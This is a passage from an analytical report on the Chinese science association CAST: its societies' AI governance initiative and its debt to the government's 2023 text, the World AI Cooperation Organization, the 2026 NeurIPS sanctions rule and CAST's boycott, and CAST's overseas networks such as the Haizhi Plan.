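A new organization followed three months later, but outside the UN. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to CCTV's *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026). The conference chair's statement, which Xinhua published in full, calls it the first intergovernmental organization for AI. It will be based in Shanghai and is open to all states. Its founders promise to follow the principles of the UN Charter, but its stated purpose is to help countries of the Global South develop, use and govern AI. That purpose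 is closer to the third part of the societies' initiative than to the fourth.

The chair's statement separately supports the UN's central role and two existing mechanisms, a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. Neither the statement nor CCTV's report credits the societies with any of these steps. The founding of the new organization therefore shows that the government was moving in a similar direction, but it does not show that the societies influenced the government.

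### How much comes from the government's text

The societies modeled the Initiative on the government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which they praise in their opening paragraph. The 2023 text was still China's official position in November 2025, when the government submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025).

The societies' initiative shares some wording with the 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Chinese, both use the same phrase about working together to "jointly promote" AI governance (协力共同促进人工智能治理), and both end a passage with AI that benefits humanity and a "community with a shared future". The societies' English opening, on the "fast development" of AI and its "huge opportunities", closely follows the ministry's text. The main political positions are also the government's. The 2023 text already called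 for human control of AI, opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, and supported discussions within the UN on an international institution. The societies went a little further on the last point by asking to advance the process of founding one.

The government wanted AI technologies that people can review, monitor, trace and trust. The societies borrow this wording but apply it to academic integrity and the publication of research. The change suits societies that edit journals, but it weakens the demand somewhat, because it now covers papers about AI systems rather than the systems themselves.

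According to the ministry's Chinese text, the government asks states to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws when they supply AI products abroad, and asks the major powers to be prudent about military AI. The societies' Initiative covers neither subject, even though one signatory, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, works in a partly military field.

The initiative's clearest addition is its passage on self-replication and escape, which the 2023 text does not mention. Its attention to journals and academic exchange is also new. The 2023 text already called for putting ethics first and for a system of ethics review, so the emphasis on ethics is not new. The societies therefore contributed professional content, but they fitted it into the government's existing political framework.

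### What the text leaves open

The Initiative has no deadlines, thresholds or enforceable duties. It does not create a committee to follow up on the pledges, and it has no provision for signatories to report on them. It also has no provisions specifically for AI companies, though they build the most capable systems.

The chair's statement from Shanghai, also non-binding, is more specific on two of these points. It calls on leading AI companies to be cautious and to fit their large models with the necessary guardrails. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, it calls for clear limits on what they may decide and a way to trace their actions. The Initiative does not mention agents, but Digital Watch reported that an expert at its release, Cui Yong of Tsinghua University, warned of unclear responsibility for machines' decisions, agents used in telecom fraud, and data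 leaking across borders when agents connect to each other.

China issued a separate International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan at the July conference. According to CCTV, it covers ethics across AI's whole life cycle and different controls for different risk levels. CCTV does not mention a role for CAST or its societies in drafting the plan.

### The pledges and CAST's regular work

Much of what the societies promised continues CAST's earlier work. In October 2024, CAST hosted a session on AI safety at its World Science and Technology Development Forum, according to CGTN. Wan Gang, then CAST's chairman, asked countries to bring their AI laws, regulations and standards closer together, and to better assess whether AI is credible, reliable and controllable. The Initiative repeats both requests, calling for mutual recognition of standards and for risk assessment.

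At the session, Zhang Ping, a researcher at the university that hosts CAAI, described how a fraudster used a deepfake of a company's chief financial officer to trick a finance employee in Hong Kong out of up to 200 million Hong Kong dollars of the company's money. His team was working on "superalignment", methods to keep very capable AI in line with human values. Zhang Jianwei, a robotics researcher, compared training a robot to educating a child and argued that developers should give robots moral models and data before deploying them.

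This exchange between experts is useful, and it supports the societies' claim that they can bring specialists together. But CGTN reported only speeches and research plans, with no agreed test or standard. The Initiative, which came eighteen months later, does not provide one either.

CAST's network spread the text quickly. That same afternoon, the youth science educators, who had not signed it, called on science teachers to put its ideas into practice and observe its ethical and safety limits. The educators added no course, teaching material or timetable.

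## The 2026 boycott of the NeurIPS conference and its work abroad

CAST began its boycott of NeurIPS on 27 March 2026, the same day the conference's organizers withdrew the rule that had provoked it. CAST stopped paying for scholars to attend and stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers in applications for its own projects, but it did not forbid anyone to submit a paper. Its older work with international science bodies and Chinese experts overseas attracts less attention, although American analysts have studied overseas networks of this kind as a security risk.

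### From the handbook to the apology

A nonprofit foundation in California runs NeurIPS. On 23 March it published the handbook for the 2026 conference, which said that US law barred the foundation from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represent sanctioned institutions. The conference therefore could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned blog analysis that reproduces the original wording, points out that the tool searches several lists at once, some of which carry much lighter penalties than others.

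Researchers in China took the link to mean that some of the country's best-known technology companies could no longer publish at NeurIPS. The Wire China reported that the database included the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee peer review.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a CAST member society, called on all computer scientists in China to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals if the organizers did not correct the rule promptly, as reported in Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026). The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members, according to *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, an AFP report in The Star.

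CAST first responded on 26 March with a commentary, accusing the organizers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange and urging scholars everywhere to resist together (Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Researchers outside China also protested. The same day, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for the conference, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

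CAST announced its boycott the next morning. Yicai Global (2026) reported the news at 11:06. If that is Beijing time, it was still the evening of 26 March in California. Baptista reported for Reuters that the organizers apologized on X "soon after" CAST's statement. They also narrowed the rule.

### Which sanctions list NeurIPS meant to apply

In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) explained that the sanctions tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond its legal obligations.

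NeurIPS's corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, applies only to institutions on the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN). The conference will consider papers from institutions that the US government classes as "Non-SDN". The rule wrongly places OFAC in the State Department. The three US lists mentioned in the coverage have very different effects.

| List | Main legal effect | Under the corrected NeurIPS rule |
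|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Freezes assets and bans Americans from almost all dealings | No submissions |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list (Treasury) | Bans Americans from trading the companies' securities | Submissions allowed |
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Restricts exports of US technology | Submissions allowed |

News reports confused these lists. Yicai Global wrote that the conference had excluded institutions on the "entity list". An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN list, but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* places both on the military-industrial list, which would allow them to submit. Reuters' first report had treated the two companies as barred, a fair reading of the handbook before the correction.

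The SDN list still affects China. Baptista described it as often used against militants and drug traffickers, but Tang reported that it includes about 873 Chinese entities. The corrected rule also excludes anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to represent a listed party or be affiliated with one. The organizers say the rule is consistent with their past policy, and Baptista reported that earlier restrictions covered only the SDN list. But Caixin Global reported that the 2026 handbook was the first to tie submissions explicitly to US sanctions.

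### What CAST did and did not do

CAST's *Statement* (2026) made three changes from 27 March:

- **Travel money:** CAST stopped accepting applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026.
- **Other conferences:** It redirected the money to leading conferences in China and to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights and interests.
- **Credit for papers:** It stopped recognizing papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as "representative achievements" in applications for CAST-funded projects.

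Representative achievements (代表作) are the works that applicants offer as their best. Researchers cannot list a NeurIPS 2026 paper as a representative achievement when applying for a CAST grant, or ask CAST to pay for the trip to Sydney. They may still submit papers to the conference, travel on a university's or company's money, and cite their papers when applying for jobs. The statement specifies no penalty for doing so.

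CAST will still recognize the academic influence of such papers if the relevant national societies have evaluated them fairly by academic norms. This lets CAST disregard the conference's acceptance of a paper without declaring the research worthless, and it leaves the judgement to societies that CAST supervises. CAST did not explain how a society would evaluate a paper, or whether a good result would help in a grant application.

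CAST's statement covers only its own projects. Universities and other funders can decide for themselves how to count a NeurIPS paper. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* therefore overstates CAST's decision by treating it as a change to China's whole system of academic evaluation, with direct effects on tenure and institutional rankings.

The informal effect was probably larger. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior reviewing role, told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit in 2026 because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. A researcher at a Chinese university was still undecided, partly because collaborators at other institutions and companies had different priorities. A public statement by a Party-led body can discourage such researchers from submitting even without a ban.

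The computer federation went further than CAST by opposing both submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Its appeal was not a legal ban either, but it threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue, which many Chinese universities consult when they judge publications. That removal could have lasted more than one year.

### Whether CAST forced the reversal

The apology came within hours of CAST's statement, but the statement may not have prompted it. The organizers had already faced two days of protest from the computer federation, refusals from reviewers, and criticism from outside China. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that they posted a vague first response on X on 26 March, before CAST announced any measures. A correction involving the foundation's lawyers may well have been under way before CAST acted.

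CAST's measures would also have hurt the conference slowly. Travel money would not matter until December, and credit for papers would not matter until researchers next applied for a project. The federation's call to stop reviewing threatened the supply of reviewers, whom the organizers needed within months. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, The Transmitter reported, and it relied on over 20,000 reviewers to assess them. A conference of that size can manage with fewer papers more easily than with fewer reviewers.

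The organizers also conceded little in the reversal. They dropped only the part of the rule that the law had never required and kept the ban on SDN-listed institutions. They say they corrected a mistake. That explanation protects their reputation, but it fits the facts, since the handbook's link covered more than the law required.

Chinese pressure as a whole probably made the correction faster and the apology fuller. CAST added to that pressure late, and its commentary of 26 March may also have had some effect. There is no good evidence that CAST's boycott was the decisive cause.

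### Legal obligation and politicized exclusion

The organizers argue that their foundation, as an American organization, must obey American sanctions wherever it holds its conference. The foundation reads the ban on providing services to SDNs as covering peer review, editing and publishing. On that reading, it must apply the SDN list no matter which countries its authors come from.

Whether US sanctions prohibit peer review is open to dispute. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has ruled on the question. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference can be lawful, but only under narrow conditions, such as no payments and no technical assistance. US law also exempts "informational materials" from sanctions, but the exemption may cover only finished papers, not the work of reviewing them.

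Earlier disputes ended in favour of openness. The Transmitter reported that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could then continue reviewing work from Iran, Cuba and three other countries. In 2019 the IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then backed down after Chinese academics protested. That case concerned export controls, however, and the Commerce Department clarified that peer review was not a controlled service. OFAC has issued no similar clarification for NeurIPS, so the foundation's lawyers could change their interpretation again.

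Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook should have disclosed whether the organizers had asked OFAC for a waiver. That is a reasonable request, because a foundation that applied unsuccessfully has a much better excuse than one that never applied.

CAST objected to more than the mistaken link. In its commentary, it called science a commonwealth of humanity and condemned the use of one country's sanctions list to decide who may take part. The computer federation likewise argued that excluding particular institutions politicizes academic exchange and violates its basic principles. The argument's strength is that peer review is supposed to judge the work, and an author's employer does not affect whether a proof or an experiment is correct. Chinese researchers also have little say over the conference's rules. *The NeurIPS Sanctions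 Controversy* found nobody from a mainland Chinese institution on the foundation's 2025 board.

The correction did not resolve this objection, because SDN-listed institutions remain excluded. But CAST's remedy has a similar fault, because it marks down papers over a dispute about the conference's rules, regardless of their quality. The reservation for national societies only partly fixes that. The remedy also burdens Chinese researchers, who did not write the handbook.

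### After the apology

CAST kept its position after the organizers apologized. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers, and there has been no sign of a change since then. The measures apply only to the 2026 conference, so CAST would have to make a new decision to continue them in 2027.

CAST has also looked for alternatives at home. In April, an organizer of a Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that CAST and other national bodies had approached several such conferences about becoming more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organizing committee, wrote on social media, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

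NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. The conference page gives no figures for papers or participants by country, so the effect of the boycott is still unknown. Some researchers at Chinese institutions stayed involved. The organizing committee includes a member from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and Yisen Wang of Peking University, who is a tutorial chair.

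The figures for 2025 give a rough baseline, but they depend on what is counted. An analysis by AI World, a tool that maps the AI industry, found that China overtook the United States in papers presented that year and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at only 12 to 15 per cent. It also cites an estimate by The Economist that about half of the 2025 papers involved researchers with a Chinese academic background, many of whom work abroad. CAST's measures put most pressure on researchers in China, so the mainland share is the better baseline for 2026.

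### International science bodies and AI governance

CAST's usual work abroad is less confrontational. It represents Chinese science in the International Science Council (ISC), among other bodies, and in 2024 the ISC announced a partnership with CAST to support early- and mid-career scientists from China. Salvatore Aricò, the ISC's head, expected more joint projects to follow (Bi and Long (2025), in *AI for Good Needs Governance, Int'l Cooperation*).

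Aricò was speaking at the 2025 World Science and Technology Development Forum in Beijing, part of a series in which CAST had discussed AI safety a year earlier. He said governments should weigh AI's benefits and harms before deciding how strictly to regulate it, and scientists should advise policymakers without dictating the answer. His remarks were general, and Bi and Long do not connect the partnership with any AI project.

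CAST's UN consultative status and its booth at the Internet Governance Forum give it access to debates on AI governance, but no vote on what governments agree. CAST may have a better opportunity in the contacts that young scientists make through the ISC, because some of them will later sit on the committees that write standards and research norms. Building these contacts would fit He Junke's aim of placing more Chinese scientists in senior international posts, but it would take years to show results, and a prolonged boycott of leading conferences would work against it.

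### The Haizhi Plan and Western scrutiny

CAST also seeks help from Chinese scientists abroad. Its main programme for them is the Haizhi Plan (海智计划), whose full Chinese name means roughly "action plan for overseas talent to serve the country". CAST started it in 2004 with Chinese scientific associations overseas. Experts can take part without moving back to China, for example by giving advice or joining a project.

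American analysts have examined networks of this kind as possible channels for technology transfer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, both published studies on the subject in 2020. The concern has a factual basis, since the Haizhi Plan's stated aim is to bring foreign expertise to China, but much of this exchange is legal and ordinary in science. The plan's existence does not show that any particular expert handed over protected technology, or how much knowledge about AI reached China through it.

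Researchers in the United States warn that suspicion also does harm. According to The Wire China, the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under the first Trump administration, ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told the magazine that people now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said that applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University had become very hard to find.

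Joint research was already shrinking before the NeurIPS dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI cooperation between China and the United States peaked in 2019.
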